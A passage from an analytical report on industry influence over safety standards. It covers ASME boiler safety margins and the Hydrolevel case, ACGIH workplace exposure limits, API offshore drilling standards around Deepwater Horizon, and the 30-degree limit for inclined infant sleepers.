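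Manufacturers gained export sales, and their customers paid for less steel. The saving was often smaller than the table suggests, because the code also limits stress to two-thirds of yield strength. For a steel that yields at 24,000 psi, that limit is 16,000 psi, so the cut in the safety factor from 4 to 3.5 raises the allowed stress by about 7 per cent instead of 14.

There were technical reasons for a lower margin, including better ways of finding hidden flaws and the quality control systems that ASME had required since 1973. Bernstein and Yoder also cite long satisfactory experience, but experience with a margin of 4 is only indirect evidence about a margin of 3.5. It seems that foreign competition prompted the change and the technical evidence then permitted it. The committees have also sometimes decided against producers' interests, as when new data led them to significantly reduce the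 stresses allowed at high temperatures.

ASME went further for vessels built under a separate set of rules, Division 2. The forum's engineers say the margin for these vessels fell from 3.0 to 2.4 in 2007. The Welding Research Council's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998) had included proposals for margins as low as 1.8, along with changes to design and construction requirements.

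### Did the code stop the explosions?

The early counts are rough. ASME gives 159 explosions for 1880, while Hartford counted 170. The boiler handbook *Steam* gives 198 for 1887 and says that many others went unrecorded. With about 100,000 boilers in service by 1890, roughly one in 500 exploded each year. Totals were higher in the early 1900s, perhaps partly because more boilers were in use.

Figures for the years after adoption are harder to find. Cook gives no later total to compare with his figures for the early 1900s, and ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to its code "outstanding" without giving a count. Boiler explosions are now much rarer, but without yearly figures it is hard to say how much of the decline came after the code was adopted.

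Insurers' records suggest that a construction code could have prevented only some of the danger. In 1915 inspectors found 178,992 defects in insured boilers, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*. More than half were scale, sediment or corrosion, which build up in use. The faults most likely to date from manufacture (defective riveting, bracing and staybolts, and badly made plates) made up less than 3 per cent. Fractured plates, some of which may have resulted from poor design, added about 2 per cent. These figures don't measure severity, though, and one hidden crack can do more damage than a great deal of scale.

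Fitch reports that insurers spent about half of their premium income on inspection and that it reduced their losses. He was writing as an underwriter, but his claim is plausible because an insurer that overspent on inspection would have lost money. Inspection could not catch everything. Farm Collector reprints a report of a well-made, well-kept boiler that exploded at its usual pressure and killed a Hartford inspector who had been in the room for no more than five minutes.

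Most locomotive boilers were uninsured, so they offer a partial test of government rules on their own. The federal Interstate Commerce Commission began to require its approval of their design, construction and inspection a few years before Fitch wrote in about 1916, and he saw a noticeable fall in explosions within a year or two. The period was short, and the commission regulated design and inspection together, but the result suggests that government could reduce explosions without insurers or ASME's code.

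Better steel also helped, but steel plate had replaced wrought iron in boiler drums before 1900. As for state law, the National Board's *Recommended Boiler and Pressure Vessel Safety Legislation* argues that guidelines do little to protect the public unless the law requires them. The board's members enforce such laws, so they have an interest in making this argument. Alabama, the 49th state to pass a boiler safety act, began inspections only in 2004, according to its Department of Labor. Comparing its earlier accident record with those of neighbouring states could help separate the effect of the law from that of the code.

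### How two officers used the code against a competitor

The code requires heating boilers to have a low-water fuel cutoff, which shuts off the fuel before the boiler runs dry and possibly explodes. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel, a newer company, sold one with a time delay, so that surges and bubbles in the water would not trigger it unnecessarily. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, from M&M.

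An M&M vice president, John James, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. The subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive at Hartford, the boiler insurer. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) describes how the two men helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. Another M&M executive signed it. ASME's staff routinely forwarded such letters to the subcommittee's chairman, so Hardin answered a question he had helped write. He treated the reply as "unofficial", and therefore the rest of the subcommittee did not have to review it.

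The reply, sent on ASME stationery, warned that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would not fall to a dangerous level. This was misleading, because a cutoff placed high enough would stop the fuel in time even with a delay. M&M's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed to meet the code. By the time Hydrolevel demanded a correction in 1972, James had become chairman of the subcommittee. ASME conceded that the code did not prohibit time delays, but customers remained wary. James's part in the first letter became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel then sued. By the time of the trial, it had sold its remaining assets for salvage.

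*Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (Hoke, 2011) reports that M&M settled for $725,000 and Hartford for $75,000. ASME refused to settle and eventually faced a judgment of $4.5 million. The Supreme Court held ASME liable for antitrust violations that its officers committed with "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders had reason to believe they spoke for ASME. ASME was liable even if it had not approved the scheme and the officers had not meant to benefit it. The majority reasoned that making liability depend on approval would encourage ASME to remain ignorant of what its officers were doing. Justice Powell, dissenting, noted that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about this code alone, and argued that one fraudulent answer should not expose a non-profit organisation to potentially crippling damages.

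Hoke writes that ASME and other standards organisations have since changed their procedures to require consensus on interpretations as well as on the standards themselves. By 2007 ASME was publishing its written interpretations with updates to the code, so competitors could see them (ASME, 2007). In the front matter of its *Rules for Construction of Pressure Vessels* (2015), ASME accepts responsibility only for interpretations issued under its official procedures, which exclude interpretations by individuals.

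The scheme raised a rival's costs by making the code appear stricter than it was, with no gain in safety. It also exposed a weakness in rules that balance a committee by members' employers. An insurer's employee would normally count as a check on manufacturers, but Hoke notes that Hartford's owner bought M&M shortly afterwards. As in *Allied Tube*, no one was held responsible until an injured competitor sued.

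### Why the code worked

Boiler failures are sudden and hard to dispute, and engineers can measure a vessel's strength by bursting a test one before anyone gets hurt. Manufacturers therefore could not argue indefinitely about whether a wall was too thin. They could still argue about how much extra strength was worth paying for, and the cut in the safety factor to 3.5 shows that commercial pressure influenced the decision.

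The committee included insurers, who were well funded and lost money when boilers failed. Many safety committees have no such member. By Fitch's time, the insurers' policies covered property damage and the boiler owner's liability for deaths and injuries, so their interest partly overlapped with the public's. They could pay an engineer to represent that interest at meetings, and their inspectors supplied evidence that did not come from manufacturers.

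Independent inspection probably mattered at least as much as the margin, since many defects developed after a boiler left the factory. California accepted insurers' inspections in place of its own but required the inspectors to hold a state certificate of competency. State law also stopped manufacturers from ignoring the code.

Regular revision let ASME respond to new materials and evidence, but it also gave producers repeated chances to seek a lower safety margin. This was less dangerous for boilers than it might be for other products, because a serious mistake would probably show up in accident records and insurance claims. If a product took thirty years to make people ill, an insurer could collect premiums for decades before paying a claim, and the committee could lower the margin several times before anyone noticed the harm.

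## Workplace limits for toxic substances

Many chemicals harm workers slowly. A cancer may appear twenty years after a worker first breathed the solvent that caused it. By then the worker may have changed jobs, and nobody may remember how much was in the air. For decades, US employers and officials took their limits for such chemicals mainly from a volunteer committee of the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH). Industrial hygienists measure and control hazards at work. Despite its name, ACGIH is a private association with no formal ties to the government. Its first members were federal, state and local officials, but academics and industry consultants joined within a few years.

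### What a threshold limit value is

ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* defines a threshold limit value (TLV) as a concentration of a substance in the air to which, it is believed, nearly all workers may be exposed day after day over a working lifetime without adverse health effects. Most TLVs are averages over an eight-hour day, but some are ceilings that the concentration must never exceed. Exposure to 19 parts per million (ppm) for four hours and 1 ppm for the next four meets an average limit of 10 ppm but exceeds a ceiling of 10 ppm.

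Usually one committee member drafts the case for a proposed limit, which ACGIH calls the documentation. The evidence may include animal tests, experiments on volunteers, and factory reports that cover both air measurements and workers' health. The committee has traditionally given most weight to human evidence and used animal tests until better evidence was available. When it relies on animal tests, it sets the limit below the harmful dose by a margin that varies. In 1986 the committee claimed that it had traditionally used safety factors of 100 to 1,000 for carcinogens. Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, point out that its limit for vinyl chloride was only one-tenth of a concentration that gave animals cancer.

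The committee publishes a notice of each intended change and asks for data before adopting it. The members are unpaid, and one meeting may cover 20 to 30 substances. In the mid-1980s the committee's annual budget was $30,000, mostly spent on travel and lodging.

ACGIH maintains that TLVs are not consensus standards. Its *TLV/BEI Position Statement*, which its board adopted in 2002, says that a consensus standard has to be acceptable to all interested parties, whereas a TLV is a scientific opinion about health that ignores cost and feasibility. In 1948, however, the committee acknowledged balancing health against the cost to industry.

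The case is still relevant to consensus standards because experts with ties to producers helped set limits that the government then made law. The committee also had no equivalent of ANSI's one-third cap on any interest category. The case therefore tests whether leaving a limit to experts, instead of having interest groups negotiate it, keeps commercial interests out.

### How the 1968 list became law

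Section 6(a) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 let the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopt existing federal standards and national consensus standards without a public hearing or comment. According to OSHA, the TLVs qualified as existing federal standards because the government had already applied the 1968 list to its contractors under an older law, the Walsh-Healey Public Contracts Act. OSHA also adopted some consensus limits from the American Standards Association, ANSI's predecessor.

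According to FACOSH (2019), a federal advisory council on workplace safety, the Labor Department adopted exposure limits set by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) on 29 May 1971. That August, the department reissued the rule with the limits printed in its own tables, so ACGIH's later revisions did not change the law.

OSHA (2014) reported that 95 per cent of its exposure limits, which cover fewer than 500 chemicals, had not changed since 1971. Since 1970 the agency has issued full standards with new limits for only 16 agents, and it calls many of the old limits "outdated and inadequate".

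### Where the evidence came from

Castleman and Ziem, two independent occupational health consultants, reviewed ACGIH's 1986 documentation for all of the nearly 600 chemicals it covered. Wherever the text cited an unpublished company report, letter or conversation, they judged whether that source had been important in setting the limit or in classifying the substance as a carcinogen. They concede that other experts would have judged a few cases differently.

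Castleman and Ziem found that unpublished company information had been important for 89 substances and the only basis for another 15, a total of 104, or more than one-sixth of the list. They then tried to obtain the evidence. New Jersey's health department had asked ACGIH and the companies for references on 67 substances, and nine of the 17 companies sent old documents or commented on their work. Castleman and Ziem also searched the committee's surviving files at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research institute. They found written copies of far less than half of the unpublished material.

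Some of the evidence for workplace limits was weak from the start. ACGIH's documentation for zinc stearate, a powder used in rubber factories, cited many years of observations without adverse effects. B.F. Goodrich, the company named as the source, had thrown away the relevant letter and said that nobody had done an organised study of the workers.

In January 1968 the committee announced that it was considering lower limits for two lead compounds added to petrol. On 1 April, a DuPont employee reported, apparently by telephone, that workers exposed to more than the existing limits had urinary lead levels not significantly above the high end of normal. The committee met over the next two days and decided to raise both limits. Six months earlier, the lead industry's foremost medical expert, Robert Kehoe, had privately told the chairman that he would not risk putting men to work at the existing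 limits.

Companies also had people on the committee. Dow Chemical had supplied data since the 1960s, and one of its toxicologists joined as a liaison member in 1970, the year Congress passed the act that would make TLVs enforceable. His colleague Theodore Torkelson was his alternate, and a DuPont hygienist joined in 1972. ACGIH listed such members as consultants and said they did not officially vote, but they drafted the documentation for their own employers' products. Like a task group on a standards committee, they could influence the result without a vote. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, found from committee records that the committee had assigned more than 40 Dow products to Torkelson and 20 DuPont products to DuPont employees.

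Companies held most of the data, so relying on them does not prove that a limit was too high. Herbert Stokinger, the government toxicologist who chaired the ACGIH committee that set the limits, had complained in 1969 that the chemical industry's contribution was "pathetic". A bigger concern is that companies may have chosen to send data that favored higher limits. In a 1966 memo, DuPont described reporting data to ACGIH as particularly important when the company felt that an exposure limit was too low. Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts health official who retired from the committee in 1975, wrote that industry representatives often recommended limits much higher than the levels at which their own plants took action.

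### Health effects or existing exposures?

In *But They Are Not Thresholds* (1990), Roach and Rappaport reviewed the published human studies that the committee had cited. In the 1976 documentation, 225 of 488 TLVs were based at least partly on human experience. Roach and Rappaport collected 80 per cent of the published references and discarded those that were unclear about exposures, effects or the number of people. They did the same for the 1986 edition, this time seeking only studies of people exposed at or below the TLV.

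| | 1976 edition | 1986 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Substances with usable data | 70 | 29 |
| Groups of people studied | 158 | 72 |
| People affected at or below the TLV | 17% | 14% |
| r² between exposure (as a multiple of the TLV) and share affected | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| r² between TLV and measured exposure | 0.26 | 0.61 |

The r² figures give the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. If the TLVs had tracked health closely, groups exposed well above them should have suffered much more than groups exposed below them. In the 1976 data, exposure relative to the TLV accounted for only 0.5 per cent of the variation in how many people were affected. The TLVs followed the exposures found in the studies much more closely, and were typically within a factor of two of the average exposure. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the limits probably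 represented what the committee thought industry could achieve.

The correlations with exposure are weaker evidence than they seem. Employers tend to control the most poisonous substances most tightly, so even limits based only on medical evidence would correlate with existing exposures to some extent. Some employers may also have been trying to meet the TLV. The search for the 1986 sample excluded exposures above the TLV, which probably raised the correlation.

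The number of people affected at or below the limits is harder to dismiss, although the typical group studied had only about ten people and some of the effects were mild. Irritants affected 93 of the 174 people exposed at or below the 1976 limits, many of them volunteers in short experiments. But in one chemical plant, 7 of the 14 operators developed chloracne, a skin disease, at one-tenth of the threshold limit value for a chlorinated compound.

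Roach and Rappaport also compared the committee's reasoning with the original papers for 28 substances. For 21 of them, researchers had already reported adverse effects below the TLV. For styrene, a chemical used to make plastics, the committee noted mild symptoms in half of the people exposed to 100 ppm and then recommended that level as the limit.

Stokinger's explanation supports their conclusion more directly than the correlations do. In a 1968 paper, he wrote that industrial experience allowed "realistic" limits without the large safety factors that led to "wasteful over-engineering of plant processes".

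### Vinyl chloride and benzene

Vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, had a threshold limit value (TLV) of 500 ppm in 1961, when Torkelson and his colleagues at Dow published animal tests that showed effects at 100 ppm. They recommended a limit of 50 ppm. The committee proposed that figure, but in early 1966 Stokinger met 50 company representatives in Pittsburgh and heard that 50 ppm might be too low. Torkelson then suggested waiting for more experience, and the committee postponed the change.

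The 500 ppm limit for vinyl chloride was still on the 1968 list that OSHA adopted. In 1971 the committee lowered the TLV to 200 ppm, after Dow reported abnormal liver function in workers exposed to about 300 ppm. In 1974 it emerged that vinyl chloride workers had died of angiosarcoma, a rare liver cancer, and that the gas had caused similar tumours in animals at 250 ppm and at 50 ppm.

| Year | ACGIH's TLV | OSHA's legal limit |
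|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 500 ppm | None |
| 1971 | 200 ppm | 500 ppm |
| 1974 | 200 ppm | 1 ppm |
| 1977 | 5 ppm | 1 ppm |

The industry met OSHA's limit of 1 ppm and soon resumed its growth, which showed that exposures in the 1960s had been a poor guide to what manufacturers could achieve once the law required it. In 1966 the committee had put off a TLV of 50 ppm, which would still have been unsafe. It set a new TLV only after the deaths and three years after OSHA acted, and that TLV was still five times the legal limit.

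A consensus body adopted an average limit of 10 ppm for benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia, before ACGIH's experts did. ACGIH reduced its TLV from 100 ppm in 1946 to 25 ppm in 1957, and made 25 ppm a ceiling in 1963. ANSI's 1969 consensus standard set the 10 ppm average but allowed brief peaks of up to 50 ppm, and OSHA adopted it instead of the TLV. ANSI's limit was stricter than the TLV on a worker's average exposure but looser on peaks. ACGIH had proposed a 10 ppm average in 1968 but did not adopt it until 1977. OSHA tried to lower its limit to 1 ppm in 1978, lost in the Supreme Court in 1980, and issued that limit in 1987.

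### What ACGIH said and what it changed

Stokinger replied in 1988 that in more than forty years no workers whose exposures stayed at or below the TLVs had suffered serious health effects. Dow's benzene workers are a possible counterexample. Company epidemiologists counted four deaths from myelogenous leukaemia when they would have expected 0.9, and an OSHA scientist put the group's average exposure at 5.5 ppm, lower than any TLV that ACGIH had then set for benzene. Four deaths is a small number, but benzene is known to cause this disease. Ernest Mastromatteo, the committee's chairman in 1988, said that TLVs were health-based and that each had to have published documentation, though they might not protect some unusually susceptible workers.

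ACGIH also objected to the way governments used its numbers. In March 1988 its board approved a policy, which appears in OSHA's *Permissible Exposure Limits*, stating that ACGIH does not develop TLVs as legal standards or advocate using them as such. ACGIH's *Public Affairs and Communication Policy* (2022) repeats that regulators should first analyse costs, control options and other factors. The warning is reasonable, but it gives little help to workers whose legal limits are TLVs from 1968.

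Critics disagreed about how far ACGIH had reformed. Rappaport wrote in 1993 that it had developed formal procedures against conflicts of interest. Castleman and Ziem replied that the policy amounted to an understanding that members would discuss any suspected conflict with the chair. Members did not have to disclose their consulting income, even to ACGIH, and ACGIH had declined to bar them from working on limits for products made by companies that paid them.

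ACGIH removed the unpublished company sources from its documentation and cited only published literature. But for 85 per cent of the substances whose documentation it revised in 1991, nobody had reviewed the TLV itself in the previous five years. A limit that had depended on a company's letter could therefore stay the same after ACGIH removed the letter from the references.

### Why the legal limits froze

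OSHA tried to update its list in 1989 with a single rule covering 428 substances. According to OSHA (1993), the rule left 51 of those limits unchanged, raised one, and did not consider another 168 substances in the agency's tables. For most of the others, OSHA again relied on ACGIH, using its 1987 TLVs. NIOSH considered 98 of the TLVs too permissive. The Chemical Manufacturers Association supported the rule, but other industry groups challenged it in court, as did the AFL-CIO, the national federation of trade unions.

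In July 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule because OSHA had not supported it with substantial evidence (ELR, *AFL-CIO v. OSHA*, 1992). According to NOAA's *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*, OSHA went back to enforcing the older limits, from the 1971 list, on 22 March 1993.

The law let OSHA adopt the original list of limits in 1971 without a hearing, but OSHA has to defend each new limit with evidence that can withstand a court challenge. Between 1971 and 1989, it issued 24 standards for individual substances. At that pace, replacing 428 limits one at a time would take about 320 years.

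OSHA now publishes its legal limits beside stricter ones from California, NIOSH and ACGIH. It recommends that employers consider using the stricter limits but cannot require employers to follow them. When the agency asked for ideas on updating its list of limits in 2014, its head, David Michaels, said that workers were being exposed to chemicals at levels that were "legal, but not safe" (EHS Today, *OSHA*, 2014).

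## Offshore drilling standards before and after Deepwater Horizon

Federal rules for offshore oil drilling relied heavily on standards from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which was also the industry's main lobbying organisation. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil leaked into the Gulf over the next 86 days. President Obama set up the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to find the causes. The Commission criticised the rig's operators and the government, and also argued that API's lobbying had damaged its standards.

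### Writing the standards and opposing the rules

API began in 1919 as a trade association and published its first standard, on drill pipe threads, in 1924. It has since written nearly 700 standards and recommended practices, according to Nieves-Zárate's *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* (2023).

API's formal process resembles that of other American standards bodies. *Continuous Improvement Is Essential*, a working paper by the Commission's staff, explains that a standard needs two-thirds of the votes cast, as in ANSI's example, and approval from a majority of everyone eligible to vote. ANSI has approved these procedures and audits them. Committee members represent companies or other interests whose business the standard directly affects, including users and manufacturers. But the user of a blowout preventer, the stack of valves that can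 shut a well in an emergency, is an oil company or a drilling contractor, so a committee can balance users against manufacturers without including anyone who speaks for rig workers or coastal towns. Federal and state regulators did take part. According to API's procedures, its standards reflect current industry practice, which the staff paper notes is not necessarily the best practice.

Until 2010 the Interior Department's Minerals Management Service (MMS) regulated offshore drilling, and it adopted many American Petroleum Institute (API) standards as regulations. A survey published in 2010 found that 14 national regulators cited API standards 225 times, more than any other organisation's, and that almost half of these citations were American. API (2012) claimed more than 350 citations in federal regulations, presumably counting other agencies' rules. Citing a standard let MMS use the industry's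 expertise and avoid some of the work of writing its own rules, which could take a decade or more.

The American Petroleum Institute (API) lobbied to keep some of its standards voluntary. In 1991 the Minerals Management Service (MMS) began work on a rule that would have required offshore companies to run a safety management programme, a documented system for finding and controlling hazards. API asked MMS to wait while it wrote its own standard. MMS agreed and took part in the work, and API published Recommended Practice 75 as guidance in 1993. When MMS pursued a mandatory rule again in 2006 and 2009, API argued that the industry had an admirable safety record, that voluntary programmes could better suit each company's culture, and that a detailed plan on paper would not ensure better performance.

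The last argument had some merit, as later audits showed. But many operators in the Gulf already used such systems in the North Sea and Canada, so the rule would have required little new from them. The threat of regulation in 1991 had led to a standard, but the industry avoided being required to follow it for almost twenty years.

### The "lowest common denominator"

In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of its final report, the Commission concluded, partly from statements by industry officials, that API's lobbying compromised its ability to set reliable drilling safety standards. One unnamed representative said API's proposed safety standards increasingly failed to reflect "best industry practices" and instead expressed the "lowest common denominator." The Commission took this to mean a standard that almost all operators could readily achieve.

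This claim comes from one representative's testimony. Testing it would require counting, for a sample of API standards, how many operators already met each one when API adopted it, and the Commission did not present such a count. The representative may have known the committees well, but may also have worked for a company that already followed stricter practices and would have gained if its rivals had to match them.

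The history of API's cementing standard gives the claim some support. MMS found that cementing problems were the leading contributor to well control incidents between 1992 and 1996, and in August 2000 it urged a new API work group to improve the industry's practices. Elmer Danenberger, a former federal offshore regulator, writes on his blog, Bud's Offshore Energy, that disagreements within the group long delayed the standard and that some participants reportedly wanted a weaker version. API finished it only after the Macondo blowout. Danenberger's account of what participants wanted is second-hand, but bargaining theory predicts a long deadlock when failure to agree means having no standard and some members are content with that.

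The Commission also noted that from 2004 to 2009 the offshore fatality rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, though many of the same companies operated in both. This suggests that regulation or company culture made a difference. The comparison is weak evidence about API's standards because it covers many kinds of fatal accident. The Commission's own staff also warned that organisations collect offshore accident data in different ways, which makes comparisons between countries unreliable.

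### What the rules required at Macondo

While a crew drills a well, heavy drilling mud holds back the oil and gas. The crew then pumps cement around the bottom of the steel pipe that lines the well, to seal it. Before the rig leaves, the crew replaces some of the mud with seawater, which is lighter, so the cement has to withstand more pressure. The loss of pressure inside the well, in pounds per square inch (psi), is:

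0.052 × difference in density (pounds per gallon) × depth replaced (feet)

BP planned to replace about 8,300 feet of mud with seawater. If the mud weighed 14 pounds per gallon and the seawater 8.6, the pressure at the bottom would fall by 0.052 × 5.4 × 8,300, or about 2,300 psi.

The table draws on the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. Halliburton supplied the cement, and Transocean owned the rig.

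| Subject | Federal rule in April 2010 | What happened at Macondo |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the cement | At least 500 feet above every layer containing oil or gas | BP's permit applications did not give the height of the top layer |
| Quality of the cement mix | No required tests or criteria for results | Some of Halliburton's own tests showed that the mix was unstable |
| Negative-pressure test | None | The crew ran one and misread the result |
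| Depth of the final cement plug | Top no more than 1,000 feet below the seabed | MMS let BP set the plug about 3,000 feet below |
| Test pressure for the annular preventers, ring-shaped seals in the blowout preventer | 70 per cent of rated pressure, or a pressure MMS approved | MMS approved 3,500 psi, a reduced pressure |

The 500-foot rule was the only cementing requirement that MMS staff said they routinely enforced, but MMS could not check compliance without knowing where the oil and gas were. For example, cement that reached up to a depth of 17,300 feet would comply if the highest oil or gas was at 17,800 feet or deeper.

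The rules required cement to "properly control" the pressure and fluids in the rock but set no criteria for judging whether it did. Operators had to investigate signs of a bad cement job, but MMS staff admitted that a positive-pressure test would satisfy this requirement. That test checks whether the well can hold pressure from the inside, but not whether the cement has sealed out the oil and gas.

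A negative-pressure test checks whether the well is sealed. The crew lowers the pressure inside the well below the pressure of the oil and gas outside, then watches for flow or a build-up of pressure. Industry experts agreed that the test was crucial in a well like Macondo, but MMS neither required it nor set a criterion for passing. BP told MMS that it would run one anyway. The result clearly showed that oil and gas were leaking in, but BP's supervisors on the rig accepted an implausible explanation from experienced Transocean workers and treated the test as a success.

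A written criterion, such as no flow and no rise in pressure for 30 minutes, would have made that mistake harder. The National Academies' *Regulatory Reform* (2012) points out that no regulator had to review the result before work continued and suggests that a review might have exposed the leak.

The companies and the government were also to blame, not just API's standards. The Chief Counsel's team traced every technical failure at Macondo to poor management by the companies, and Halliburton's managers let the cement job go ahead despite the laboratory's results. MMS waived limits that it did have, approving the deeper plug less than 90 minutes after BP applied, on the basis of a 40-word explanation. The district office had one drilling engineer to review several hundred permits a year. MMS also had a financial incentive to promote drilling, and it was in no position to make up for a missing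 or weak standard.

### API's reply

API had defended its standards before the Commission reported. In October 2010 it put more than 160 of them online for free, including all its safety standards. Its president, Jack Gerard, said they represented a commitment to "the highest level of safety" (Van Ryan, 2010, *The Deepwater Horizon Investigation and API's Standards*).

API objected to the Commission's report the day it came out in January 2011. *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (Van Ryan, 2011) quotes Erik Milito, an API director, who called the report "a great disservice" to the industry's workers and said it cast doubt on the whole industry because of a single incident. He added that the industry had already acted in line with the Commission's recommendations.

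One blowout is weak evidence about hundreds of standards, but the Commission also listed 79 losses of well control in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009, and API's opposition to mandatory safety management was on the public record long before the accident.

### A safety centre inside API

The Commission wanted the industry to create a safety body modelled on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. That institute inspects and grades every nuclear site every two years, then reveals the grades to all the companies' chief executives at a private meeting. An industry insurer charges less to cover sites with good grades. The Commission thought the oil industry's version had to operate apart from API, which it considered unsuited to leading reform because API was both a lobbyist and a consensus organisation.

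In March 2011 API created the Center for Offshore Safety as one of its own units. According to Nieves-Zárate, API approves the centre's board members, charter and annual plans, and reviews its publications. The board represents oil and gas producers, drilling contractors, service companies and industry associations, but has no seats for workers. By March 2021 the centre had 18 members, two fewer than in 2016. Eleven were operators, out of about 60 working in American federal waters. The centre shared safety information and helped standardise audits, but it could put little peer pressure on companies that had not joined.

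### What changed in the requirements

Some technical requirements did become stricter. New interim federal rules required operators to run negative-pressure tests on the main lengths of pipe lining a well, record the results, and submit their procedures and criteria for passing with their permit applications. This was an improvement, because a crew that had agreed in advance what counted as failure would find it harder to explain away a bad result. But the regulator did not specify the criteria, so a company could propose a lenient test.

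API's new cementing standard, Standard 65-2, requires companies to assess the risks before using nitrogen-foamed cement, which BP used at Macondo. It also sets requirements for the valves and cement at the bottom of the pipe, where the seal failed. Danenberger believes the standard would probably have prevented the blowout if API had finished it in time and the companies had complied. The companies might well not have complied, though, since they ignored warnings from their own tests.

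The National Academies found that the industry had also put too much trust in blowout preventers, despite repeated reports that they could fail. API turned its recommended practice for them into Standard 53 in 2012, and a federal rule made much of it binding in 2016. The government relaxed parts of that rule in 2019.

The biggest change outside drilling technique was that safety management became mandatory in October 2010. The industry had opposed a rule, but it had already written most of this one, which was based on API's Recommended Practice 75. A 2013 revision added four elements that API's text lacked, including workers' authority to stop unsafe work. It also required audits by outside firms in place of companies' audits of themselves. In 2015 the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which had taken over safety regulation from MMS, approved API's centre to accredit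 those auditors, and as of 2021 the centre was still the only approved accreditation body.

Nieves-Zárate concludes that API's influence over federal regulation grew after the accident, because it now helped to supervise companies as well as write their rules. Her evidence for this is strong. BSEE made three of the centre's standards binding, and the rules contained no penalties that BSEE could use against an accreditation body. The rules required the centre to avoid conflicts of interest with the auditors, but set no conditions to keep auditors independent of the operators they audit. Her study concentrates on safety management and does not examine the cementing or blowout-preventer requirements, so it probably understates how much the technical rules changed.

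Most of the change in safety management was organisational. Recommended Practice 75 still had no goal for reducing risk, no particular focus on major hazards and no adequate performance measures, and API did not fix these gaps when it revised the document in 2019. Auditors mostly worked through checklists. The third round of audits covered 52 companies' programmes, and more than 60 per cent of the deficiencies were in the same five areas that had caused trouble in the second round, including hazard analysis and equipment maintenance. Half of all the deficiencies involved companies that had written policies and procedures but had not properly put them into practice, much as API had warned when it opposed the rule.

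In its known enforcement actions, BSEE mainly punished operators for missing paperwork. In 2013 it cited twelve operators and ordered five of them to halt operations because they had not submitted their audits and audit plans. It published little about the later audits until 2020 and did not connect their findings with figures on blowouts, gas releases or failed cement jobs. It is therefore hard to tell whether companies with good audit results were any less likely to lose control of a well.

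## The 30-degree limit for infant sleepers

An inclined sleeper is a padded frame that holds a baby on its back with its head higher than its feet, and manufacturers sold it for overnight sleep. Fisher-Price, a toy company owned by Mattel, launched the first one, the Rock 'n Play, in October 2009, with a back that sloped at 30 degrees. In 2015 ASTM International published a safety standard that allowed inclined sleepers to slope up to 30 degrees. A Fisher-Price engineer had chaired the subcommittee that wrote the standard. Fisher-Price recalled all 4.7 million Rock 'n Plays in 2019, after dozens of babies died in them.

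The charge that a standard reflects the "lowest common denominator" is easier to check here than for API's standards, because the limit exactly matched the angle of the product that had created the market. Court testimony, company documents and meeting logs show much of how that happened.

### How Fisher-Price chose 30 degrees

The idea came from Linda Chapman, a Fisher-Price designer whose baby son had reflux in the late 1990s. Her paediatrician suggested raising the boy's head while he slept. By 2009 specialists had concluded that this made reflux worse, according to a Washington Post investigation that the Press Herald reprinted.

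In testimony quoted in Consumer Reports' *While They Were Sleeping* (2019), Michael Steinwachs, an engineer on the project, said the only best practice the team knew of for inclined products was that infant car seats should never exceed 45 degrees. "So we chose 30," he said, and the team considered that conservative.

Car seats were a poor guide because they are designed to protect babies in a crash. A baby has a heavy head and a weak neck, so on a slope its chin can drop onto its chest and block its airway. Researchers warned in a 2006 British Medical Journal study that babies who slept in car seats could develop life-threatening breathing problems, and the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) told parents not to leave babies in them unattended. Fisher-Price subtracted 15 degrees from a figure that nobody had shown to be safe for sleep, whereas ASME's boiler margin started from the measured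 strength of steel.

*Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a staff report from the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, describes the medical evidence Fisher-Price had. The company's internal safety committee called for research on babies' positioning three times between August 2008 and February 2009, and once rated the design "unacceptable" until the company dealt with the problem. Fisher-Price never completed research showing that the angle was safe. It consulted one doctor, the Texas family physician Gary Deegear, who said that 30 degrees was fine and that paediatricians let babies with reflux sleep in car seats for months. Sixty-two babies tried the sleeper at home, but no doctor analysed the results.

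Kitty Pilarz, who led the safety committee, told the House investigators that she had seen no research showing that 30 degrees was safe, and that people usually research things that are unsafe. That is partly true, but no other company sold an inclined sleeper, so if Fisher-Price didn't study the angle, probably nobody else would.

### A separate category

When the Rock 'n Play went on sale, ASTM's bassinet standard set no maximum angle. In April 2010 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator, proposed a bassinet rule with a limit of 5 degrees. The agency was mainly worried about infant hammocks, some of which companies had recalled because babies could suffocate in them, but the rule would also have banned the Rock 'n Play.

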